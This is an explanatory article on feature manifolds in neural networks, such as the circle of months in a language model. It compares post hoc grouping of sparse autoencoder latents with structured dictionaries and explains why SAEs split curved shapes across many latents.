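# Finding feature manifolds in neural networks: training structured dictionaries or grouping sparse autoencoder latents afterwards

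## Feature manifolds and the two ways of looking for them

A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of points that the values of a concept trace out inside a neural network. The months of the year are the standard example. A language model computes a long list of numbers when it reads the name of a month, and a plot of these lists from the right angle shows the twelve months in calendar order around a circle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to find such shapes without knowing beforehand which concepts to look for. Some train a sparse autoencoder, the field's usual tool for breaking a network's internal states into parts, and then group the parts that cover the same shape. Others train a different tool, whose parts have several dimensions from the start.

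### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 entries. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must contain any information about the text that those layers use. Many vision models compute similar vectors for patches of an image.

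The linear representation hypothesis is the usual guess about that form. It gives each concept a direction in activation space and treats an activation as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j v_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $f_j$ is the strength with which the concept is present, which is zero for most concepts on most tokens. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims in the hypothesis: that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such concepts. Feature manifolds put pressure on the first claim and leave the second alone. (Even this is a simplification. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a whole family, whose members differ in which representations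 they count as the same.)

Superposition is the storage of more features than the space has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the features can usually be recovered despite the overlap. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each present with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ gives the first feature, and the positive part of $-h$ gives the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. The variance explained for each feature, $R^2$, is therefore $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 when each is present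 five percent of the time. A linear reading never gets above 0.5, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity and on a nonlinear step in the reading.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

In a real network nobody knows the directions, and there may be more of them than dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a larger dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into one activation level for each latent, and its decoder adds up the latents' decoder directions in those proportions:

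$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + c$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. In the simplest version it is a ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and all the $d_i$. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on Llama's 4,096-entry activations, using 500 million tokens of text.

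The classic loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on the total of all activation levels, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is allowed in exchange for a smaller total. Decoder directions have length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the levels and lengthening the directions. The L1 penalty increases with the size of each level as well as with the number of active latents, so it has the known side effect of pushing the levels of active latents below their best values.

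A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. The SAE is trained on reconstruction error, usually with an auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing. Shi and colleagues cite very wide SAEs in which 90 percent of latents went dead without such a remedy. TopK lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly, instead of influencing it indirectly through $\lambda$ as with L1.

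Both rules measure sparsity latent by latent, so a concept that needs two coordinates at once counts as two active latents on every token where it appears. This is one reason SAEs tend to spread a manifold over many latents that each cover a region of it (tiling), often with much redundant overlap (dilution).

### Shapes that need more than one direction

Engels and colleagues fitted a circle of months to activations in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. With the months numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, month $\alpha$ is at the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/12,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/12)$. Separating all twelve months clearly takes two directions. Along the direction from July to January, April and October have the same value, and along any other single direction in the plane, some other pair has the same or nearly the same value.

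Two unrelated one-dimensional features together have two coordinates, just as a two-dimensional feature does. To tell these cases apart, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. They suggest that the latitude and longitude of places might split in the first way, and a code with a separate direction for each dog breed in the second. A circle splits in neither way, because one coordinate nearly determines the other.

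The circle also shows the difference between a manifold's intrinsic dimension and its embedding dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2, because the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane. A sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 (latitude and longitude) and embedding dimension 3. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 3. The intrinsic dimension is the number of ways the concept can vary, while the embedding dimension is the number of directions a dictionary needs to span the whole shape. The gap between them depends on how the shape bends. A loop that bends out of its plane still has intrinsic dimension 1, but a dictionary needs a third direction to span it.

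Spheres occur in trained models too. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts about what lies near a given star, constellation or other object in the night sky, without mentioning coordinates. They then fitted a linear map from the main components of the activations to positions on a sphere and tested it on held-out objects. The map worked in six of the seven models, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A flat star chart did not explain the data. The signal was much weaker on generic prompts about the same objects, so the sphere is prominent only when the text is about where objects are in the sky.

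### Adding manifolds together

A token rarely involves one concept alone. "March" in a sentence about a train that leaves on a Tuesday might carry a month, a weekday and a good deal else. The additive mixture of manifolds is a model of how these combine:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i + \varepsilon, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll M$$

There are $M$ manifolds, and the set $S$ contains the few that are active on this token. Each active manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ contributes one point $m_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Decomposing an activation requires finding which manifolds are active and which point each one contributes.

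The formula is a hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks satisfy it. They use it because it allows exact definitions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) adopt it on the same terms in *Structuring Sparsity*.

Statisticians have had methods for finding curved and flat shapes in data for decades, and one might expect those methods to work here. Classical manifold learning rebuilds each data point from its near neighbours on the same surface. Subspace clustering writes each point as a combination of other points from the same flat subspace, then sorts the points into clusters. Bhalla and colleagues trace the difficulty to an assumption that these methods share:

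$$x_i = U_{\ell(i)} z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The label $\ell(i)$ assigns point $i$ to exactly one subspace or manifold, with $U_{\ell(i)}$ as its basis and $z_i$ as the point's coordinates there.

Suppose the month circle and the weekday circle lie in two planes at right angles to each other in four-dimensional space. If each activation involved a month or a weekday but never both, all the data would lie in the two planes, and sorting points by plane would recover both circles. But when each activation carries both, every point is the sum of a month and a weekday and lies in neither plane, so no single cluster label is right for it. The 84 combinations sit on a torus, a doughnut-like surface that spreads through all four dimensions. Real activations would be even harder to cluster, because the set of active manifolds changes from token to token. A dictionary avoids this problem because it reconstructs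 each activation as a sum, from which one can extract the terms that belong to one manifold. Because activations mix manifolds in this way, researchers who want to use clustering have to cluster latents instead of data points.

### Evidence that the shapes exist

Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that vary one concept at a time, recorded the activation of the last token at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and plotted the results with PCA.

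| Concept | Shape | Number of inputs | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Circle | 420 | Day and time of day |
| Years | Helix | 199 | Year in a date |
| Colours | Paraboloid (bowl) | about 900 | Colour code |
| Temperature | Line | 150 | Degrees Fahrenheit |
| Age | Line | 99 | Age in years |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 | Formality of a sentence |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 | Length of a text passage |
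| Political bias | One-dimensional continuum | varies | Political slant of a statement |
| Geography | Hierarchical tree | about 4,000 | Coordinates and country |

These entries are not equally significant. A line here means an ordering with two ends, whether straight or bent. The linear representation hypothesis predicts straight lines, but a single direction cannot represent the circle, the helix or the paraboloid.

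A shape in a plot may play no part in the model's computation, so interventions are better evidence than pictures. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which month comes four months after January. They overwrote the circular coordinates of the starting month or day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as overwriting the entire activation. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also has the circles but answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, so a model can have the shape without being able to use it for this arithmetic. Bhalla and colleagues also report that the output changes smoothly when they steer along several of the shapes in the table.

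The best evidence against continuous manifolds concerns their most famous example, the weekday circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) nudged activations around this circle in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly later layers reacted. The reaction was weakest at the seven weekdays and stronger between them, as expected if the days are seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. In ordinary web text, the activations fell into seven clusters with little in between.

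Seven points on a ring still need two directions to represent them, so a single weekday direction is not enough. But if there is nothing between the points, an SAE with one latent per weekday describes the model rather well, and the objection that it broke up a manifold is much weaker. The result covers weekdays and may not extend to colours or temperatures, whose values vary continuously. Shi and colleagues add that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features, so the interpretation remains contested. Bhalla and colleagues concede in a footnote that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope.

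### The dispute

Post hoc grouping can work because an SAE with low reconstruction error must already preserve the geometry. The SAE does not record which latents belong together, but researchers can work this out afterwards by comparing decoder directions or by checking which latents fire on the same inputs. Engels and colleagues used this approach to find the circles of days, months and years in GPT-2, with SAEs that someone else had trained. Bhalla and colleagues recovered temperature, colours and political bias from Llama, along with a shape that nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Researchers do not have to fix a concept's number of dimensions in advance. However, even supporters of the approach have reservations. Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround, and the best tool available until better dictionaries exist. The company Goodfire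 writes in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its plain-language account of the same work, that it does not consider this the most efficient route.

Advocates of structured dictionaries argue that the problem with SAEs is their basic unit, the single direction. Fel and colleagues treat any dictionary method as a hypothesis about how activations arise. An SAE assumes that activations are built from isolated directions, and if that is wrong, they argue, it makes more sense to change the unit than to repair the output. Their method uses blocks of directions and limits the number of active blocks, while leaving the coordinates inside an active block free (block sparsity). Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, base a similar design on a proof. They show that when an SAE may use fewer latents at once than a feature has embedding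 dimensions, the number of decoder directions it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. Structured dictionaries require a new training run and assume that curved shapes lie in flat subspaces. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi also found that their dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than an SAE with the same budget.

The two camps overlap. Bhalla and Fel co-wrote both of the Goodfire papers, and few people defend post hoc grouping as the ideal. Researchers disagree about whether structured dictionaries are already good enough to replace it, and the answer depends on four criteria. The simplest is recovery of known shapes, meaning whether a method returns in one piece a manifold that researchers planted in synthetic data or know from earlier work. Faithfulness is how accurately the dictionary reproduces the model's activations and whether the shapes it returns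 affect the model's behaviour. The third criterion is the assumptions a method makes about the size, flatness and independence of concepts, which determine the shapes it can miss or invent. Compute includes how much computation and data training requires, and whether a team can start from an existing SAE.

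## Why an ordinary sparse autoencoder splits a manifold across many latents

A trained SAE with tens of thousands of latents usually uses far more than two of them to represent a circle. The reason is partly geometric. If only a few latents may fire for a concept at any one time, a dictionary needs many directions to reach every point of a curved shape. The training loss can also favor extra directions, even when a small set would reconstruct the shape perfectly.

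### One latent at a time on a circle

Suppose a concept's values fill the unit circle and only one latent may fire on each point. Activation levels cannot be negative, so a single latent can only reconstruct points on a ray from the origin. With $N$ latents in evenly spaced directions, the points with the largest error lie halfway between two rays, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each, so their distance to the nearest ray is $\sin(\pi/N)$.

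| Latents | Worst error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.383 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.259 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.098 | 0.997 |
| 315 | 0.010 | above 0.999 |

With only one latent active at a time, keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes 32 latents, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about ten times as many. Far fewer are needed if two latents can fire together, because the cosine and sine of the angle are two signed coordinates that reproduce every point exactly. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE would typically use one latent for each half of each axis, for a total of four, with at most two active on any point.

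The last column shows that an SAE can explain a high share of the variance even when it tiles the manifold very coarsely. Eight latents already explain 95 percent of the variance, although they reconstruct the circle as eight short dashes pointing outwards.

### The covering theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi extend this count to higher dimensions. Take a feature that occupies a subspace of dimension $d$, and consider its points at a fixed distance $t$ from the origin. A dictionary may combine at most $k$ directions on each point, with coefficients of either sign. Let $N$ be the smallest number of directions that brings every point within $\varepsilon$ of some such combination. If $k < d$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

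$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where the constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere of radius $t$ the feature covers. If $k \ge d$, then $d$ directions suffice and the error is zero.

The proof compares areas. Each set of $k$ directions spans a flat subspace, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace form a band on the sphere, with an area at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ sets of $k$ or fewer directions. Their bands must together cover a patch of fixed area, so $N^k$ must be at least proportional to $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound. The root appears because one direction can serve in many combinations, and it makes an enormous difference to the numbers:

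| Embedding dimension $d$ | Latents allowed at once $k$ | Growth of the bound when the error must be ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2 | about 3.2 times |
| 8 | 1 | 10 million times |
| 8 | 4 | 10 times |
| 8 | 8 | none (8 directions suffice) |

For the circle, the theorem's count is half of the earlier one because a signed coefficient lets each direction cover a full line instead of a ray. Sixteen directions therefore reach the same error, 0.098, as 32 non-negative latents.

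The theorem assumes that the feature fills a solid patch of the sphere, which a thin curve such as a helix does not do. A helix has embedding dimension 3, but the directions from the origin to its points form only a curve. If only one latent is active at a time, the number of latents needed for a helix therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon$, as for the circle, and not like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The rapid growth in the table applies to features that vary in many independent ways. For months or years, splitting takes dozens or hundreds of latents, not millions.

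Dalili and Mahdavi tested the case $k = 1$ on GPT-2. They used an SAE's reconstruction of the time-related part of the activations, and about ten dimensions account for 90 percent of the variance in that part. They then approximated each example with the best single decoder direction out of $N$. The largest error fell slowly as $N$ grew. At the theorem's rate for $d = 10$, doubling the number of directions cuts the error by only about 7 percent. Because the test allows only one direction per example, it doesn't show how many latents an SAE uses on such tokens.

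### What the L1 penalty rewards

The theorem matters only when $k$ is smaller than $d$, and ordinary SAEs seem to have enough active latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs that allowed 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. But the L1 penalty encourages splitting even without such a limit.

A dictionary with only the two axes reconstructs the point at 45 degrees on the unit circle, $(0.707, 0.707)$, from two levels of 0.707, which add up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A latent that points at it needs a single level of 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 41 percent higher with the two axes. An SAE can also accept a little error in exchange for smaller levels, but this changes the comparison only slightly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lowest possible loss on this point is 0.136 with the two axes and 0.098 with a latent that points at it.

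Each added latent saves less than the one before, though the saving never reaches zero. If an SAE reconstructs every point of the circle exactly from the two nearest directions, the total level averages 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24, so most of the saving comes from the first few extra latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. They fix a decoder, choose the activation levels that minimise the L1 loss on each input, and average the resulting loss over the feature's sphere. They start with the ideal compact decoder, whose $d$ perpendicular directions span the subspace. In their scaling of the loss, the penalty shrinks each active coordinate by $\lambda$, so the error has length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ where all $d$ coordinates are active. A single latent pointing in the exact direction of the input would leave an error of only $\lambda$. Adding a direction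 between the axes therefore lowers the average loss, even though the original basis already spans the subspace.

The first version of their paper, from June 2026, made the stronger claim that the loss drives any trained dictionary to the extreme where single latents each cover a small patch of the sphere. The November 2026 revision limits the result to the L1 loss with optimal activation levels and does not extend it to TopK. The restriction to optimal levels matters even for L1, because a real encoder computes its levels with one matrix multiplication and a threshold and may miss the best ones.

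TopK limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize the size of their activations. At 45 degrees, the two-axis reconstruction uses two of the $k$ latents allowed on that token, and if $k is large enough there is no reason to avoid it. Synthetic data from Dalili and Mahdavi fit this account. Each of their activations was the sum of four of 256 features, with dimensions from 1 to 16, and they trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents. When 64 latents could be active, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension, or roughly one for each half-axis: 2.0 for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four-dimensional ones and 31.8 for sixteen-dimensional ones. When only 32 could be active, the sixteen-dimensional features spread over 647 latents on average, and the variance explained within their subspaces fell from 93 to 47 percent. The four-dimensional features stayed at about eight latents. The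 SAEs fragmented a feature only when too few latents could be active to represent it, as the covering theorem would suggest.

TopK may still create a weaker pressure, because all the concepts on a token share its $k$ places. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a penalty across the samples of a training batch to reduce splitting, includes a proof that if one mixed latent reconstructs an input as well as two separate latents do, using the mixed one frees one of these places. The argument is plausible, but it concerns two latents and not a curved shape, and a free place is useful only if some other concept can fill it.

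### Common manifolds and rare features

When an SAE uses extra latents on one manifold, fewer are left for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when this becomes a serious problem. They first trained SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle, and each latent fired on a shorter arc as the number of latents rose. The total loss fell slightly with each increase, and the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

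They then treat SAE training as an allocation problem. Suppose that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then a sum over features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature alone. If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, giving a feature more than one latent does not reduce $L_i$ any further. The best allocation then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and a wider SAE finds rarer features.

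A manifold that keeps rewarding further latents changes the picture. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are very rare. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly, so that there is always a little more to gain from finer tiling. At the best allocation, one more latent would be worth the same on any feature, which makes $n_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. Two regimes follow:

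- If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a shrinking share of latents goes to new features.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, an SAE ten times as wide finds only about 5.4 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$, and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

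It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this regime. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. One of their estimates of $\alpha$, based on language model scaling laws, is between 0.07 and 0.34, though they call it highly speculative. Those numbers would put SAEs in the bad regime. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents, again one for each half-axis. They consider this arguably their most important observation. A feature that varies in strength also varies in its distance from the origin, and Engels and colleagues had seen such variation in real activations.

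This result is surprising given the L1 argument, which holds at any distance from the origin because the direct route to a point is always shorter than the route along the axes. The encoder is a plausible explanation. A ReLU latent fires when the activation reaches far enough along its encoder direction. If its threshold is set so that it fires within 15 degrees of that direction at radius 1, it does not fire at all at radius 0.5, and it fires within 61 degrees at radius 2. Such an encoder can therefore produce narrow tiles much more easily on a hollow shape than on a thick one.

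The evidence from trained dictionaries is also mixed. If SAEs tiled manifolds very finely, many decoder directions should be almost parallel to their nearest neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found considerably more in an SAE for the vision model Inception-v1, but some of those could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. A related phenomenon is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more selective ones. Shi and colleagues looked at splitting reported in GPT-2 and found no study showing that the split latents play distinct causal roles.

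### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed set of latents does the whole job. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S$ of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

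The same latents serve every point, and their levels change smoothly as the point moves. On the circle, these would be the cosine and sine coordinates. (Two non-negative latents can manage this if a constant shift keeps both levels above zero. Without the shift, the half-axis version takes four.)

The 32 rays are an example of shattering. Each latent covers its own arc, so the active latent changes as the point moves round, and two latents rarely fire together. The number of latents depends on the size of the manifold and how finely the latents tile it, but little on the embedding dimension.

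In dilution, several latents fire on each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. For example, an SAE might have 40 latents for the circle, six of which fire at any given angle. Neighbouring points share most of their active latents, while opposite points share none. Bhalla and colleagues say the total number of latents is often ten times the embedding dimension. They consider this the difficult case for interpretability because the latents provide neither a compact set of coordinates nor a clean division into regions. The three cases also produce different patterns of co-activation, which some grouping methods use.

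Capture is possible in principle, and a theorem from the same paper gives conditions for it. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension $k$ and that some $k$ decoder directions span this subspace exactly. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two different decoder directions in the dictionary. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$ (here an error bound, not the penalty weight), then an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold at a precision proportional to $\lambda$. The condition on $\mu$ is called incoherence. It ensures that no other direction looks enough like the right ones to take their place.

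For a circle, where $k = 2$, the condition requires every pair of directions in the dictionary to be more than about 70 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as parallel. For $k = 10$, the minimum is about 87 degrees. Neighbours among the 32 rays are only 11 degrees apart, so a dictionary that already tiles the circle fails the condition. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary allows, but does not predict that training will find one.

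The proof also idealises the SAE's encoder by computing activation levels with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the remaining error. An actual SAE encoder sets all its levels in a single pass, so it may activate the wrong latents even with a suitable dictionary.

### What SAEs do on Llama

To find out which case applies in practice, Bhalla and colleagues examined their SAEs of five designs, all trained on layer 19 of Llama. Two were the L1 and TopK versions. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. BatchTopK applies the budget of active latents to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more than others. Matryoshka SAEs nest their latents in groups, so a small dictionary sits inside a larger one. The main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in Llama's activations.

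Their main measure is the restricted $R^2$, which tests the definition of capture directly. It asks how well $n$ latents can reconstruct one manifold without help from the rest. The researchers run the SAE on inputs where the manifold is active. They select the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the manifold, remove its share, and repeat until they have $n$ directions. They then set all other latents to zero, keep the levels that the SAE actually produced for the selected ones, and decode:

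$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat{m}_j^{(n)} \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar{m} \rVert^2}$$

Here $m_j$ is the manifold's true contribution to input $j$, $\hat{m}_j^{(n)}$ is the reconstruction from the $n$ selected latents, and $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution. If the latents captured the manifold, $R^2$ would be close to 1 once $n$ reached the embedding dimension.

On Llama, the variance explained, averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, kept rising as Bhalla and colleagues added latents, and it levelled off only well beyond the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Because this result is an average, some SAE may still capture some manifold. The measurement is also less clean than on synthetic data, where the true contribution of each manifold is known. For example, the weekday prompts also mention a time of day, and latents that reconstruct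 this other variation could raise the number of latents needed. Still, the measure can detect capture, since TopK SAEs came close to it on synthetic mixtures at some sparsity settings.

The finding covers designs without an L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi offer their L1 result as part of the explanation for dilution, but it cannot be the whole explanation if TopK and BatchTopK SAEs behave the same way. Competition for a limited budget and the shortcomings of one-pass encoders could both contribute, and the Llama experiments do not separate their effects.

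For prompts containing years, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the ten most relevant latents in each SAE against the year. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves when they make them for brain cells. Each latent responded to a limited range or set of years, and the curves rose and fell smoothly and overlapped a lot. Most SAEs had some latents that fired once every ten years, matching the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 is then a combination of a "7" and an "eighties", much as in written numerals. This is a sensible code, but no single latent follows the whole helix.

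The researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle and marked which latent responded most strongly to each point. Different days had different latents. TopK SAEs cut the space into angular sectors, like slices of a cake, while L1 SAEs divided it with straight boundaries. Temperature is a better example of splitting, because weekdays may be seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue. Goodfire shows one latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", that fires at one end of the temperature range, and another, for extreme heat, that fires at the other end. Each label accurately describes its part of the range but doesn't indicate that the latent covers part of a scale.

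### The shape survives in the joint code

An SAE that splits a manifold across many latents can still preserve position on it. The decoder is a fixed function of the latents' activation levels, so two inputs with identical levels have identical reconstructions. If the SAE reconstructs every point of a manifold to within $\varepsilon$, any two points more than $2\varepsilon$ apart must differ in the level of at least one latent. The latents' levels together therefore determine position on the manifold to within at most $2\varepsilon$. On Llama, adding more latents to the reconstruction filled in the manifolds piece by piece, with each latent contributing a roughly straight segment or flat patch.

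Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some familiar complaints about SAEs, including that steering with a single latent often works badly. Suppose an activation is at 0 degrees on the unit circle. Adding one unit of the direction at 90 degrees moves it to 45 degrees, but also to a distance of 1.41 from the origin, well off the circle. Staying on the circle requires reducing one coordinate while increasing the other.

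Another complaint is that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. A circle has no preferred starting point, so two dictionaries can tile it equally well with directions that do not line up. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs using optimal transport, which matches the items in two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The decoder directions of different SAEs matched poorly, and the activation levels on random text matched only slightly better. But on inputs from a single manifold, the levels matched closely. The SAEs had learned much the same coordinate system for the shape even though their individual latents differed, so a method that finds the right group of latents can recover the shape.

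## Grouping latents after training

Post hoc methods group latents by their directions or by the inputs on which they fire. The earliest work used directions, but later work relies mostly on firing patterns because latents that cover the same manifold can point in very different directions.

### Clustering decoder directions

The method comes from Engels and colleagues, who expected the sparsity penalty to make a large SAE learn many latents in the plane of a circle. With enough of them, each latent has neighbours that point in nearly the same direction, so a clustering algorithm can find the set. The procedure has three steps:

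1. Compute the cosine similarity between decoder directions and cluster the latents. In the simplest version, a graph links every pair with a cosine above a threshold, and each connected component is a cluster.
2. Run the SAE on a large set of activations. For each one, set all latents outside the cluster to zero and decode the rest. Skip activations on which no latent in the cluster fires.
3. Project the resulting points with PCA and look for a shape, either by eye or with two numerical scores.

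The second step separates manifolds that are mixed together. A token about a Tuesday in March activates latents for both the weekday and the month, and decoding only the weekday cluster removes the month.

The threshold is also meant to separate clusters. Latents in different clusters have cosines below it, so Engels and colleagues treat the clusters' subspaces as roughly perpendicular. This approximation is loose, because a direction with a cosine of 0.49 to each of two perpendicular latents has a cosine of 0.69 to the plane they span, and the difference can grow with cluster size.

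### Two scores for a cluster

Real data rarely meet the two conditions in the definition of an irreducible feature exactly, so each score measures how close a cluster comes to splitting in one of the two ways.

The separability index concerns independent parts:

$$S(f) = \min_{R}\; I(a; b)$$

Here $f$ is the cluster's contribution to an activation, $R$ is a rotation, and $a$ and $b$ are the two parts of $f$ after the rotation. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much you can learn about one part from the other, and is zero if they are independent. A low $S$ means some rotation separates the feature into nearly independent parts. A round Gaussian cloud has an $S$ of zero. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other under any rotation, so $S$ is high.

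Engels and colleagues compute $S$ only in two dimensions, where a single angle describes the rotation. They try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each one, and estimate the mutual information from the counts. These estimates are too high when there are few points for the 1,600 cells, so $S$ could favour clusters that rarely fire.

The ε-mixture index concerns parts that are never active together:

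$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big( |v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \Big)$$

The vector $v$ and the number $c$ define a straight band across the plane, and $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits into one band. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the band's width relative to the typical size of $v \cdot f + c$, and is 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose two dog breeds are equally common and have perpendicular directions. A band along one axis then contains every example of that breed, so $M_\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. If the points are instead spread evenly around a circle, no band holds more than about 22 percent of them. The search for the best band uses gradient descent, and the band's edges start soft and sharpen over 10,000 steps.

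A promising cluster has a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. Both conditions are necessary. The Gaussian cloud also has a low $M_\varepsilon$, and the two breeds have a positive $S$ because one breed's presence rules out the other.

### What the search found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the latents of a GPT-2 SAE, which had about 25,000 latents at layer 7. Spectral clustering places items in a few dimensions according to their pairwise similarities and then groups them there. The user must choose the number of clusters in advance, and they chose 1,000. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and picked out three as the most interesting, with circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century.

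The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component follows the feature's strength, which also sets the circle's radius, so the full shape resembles a cone.

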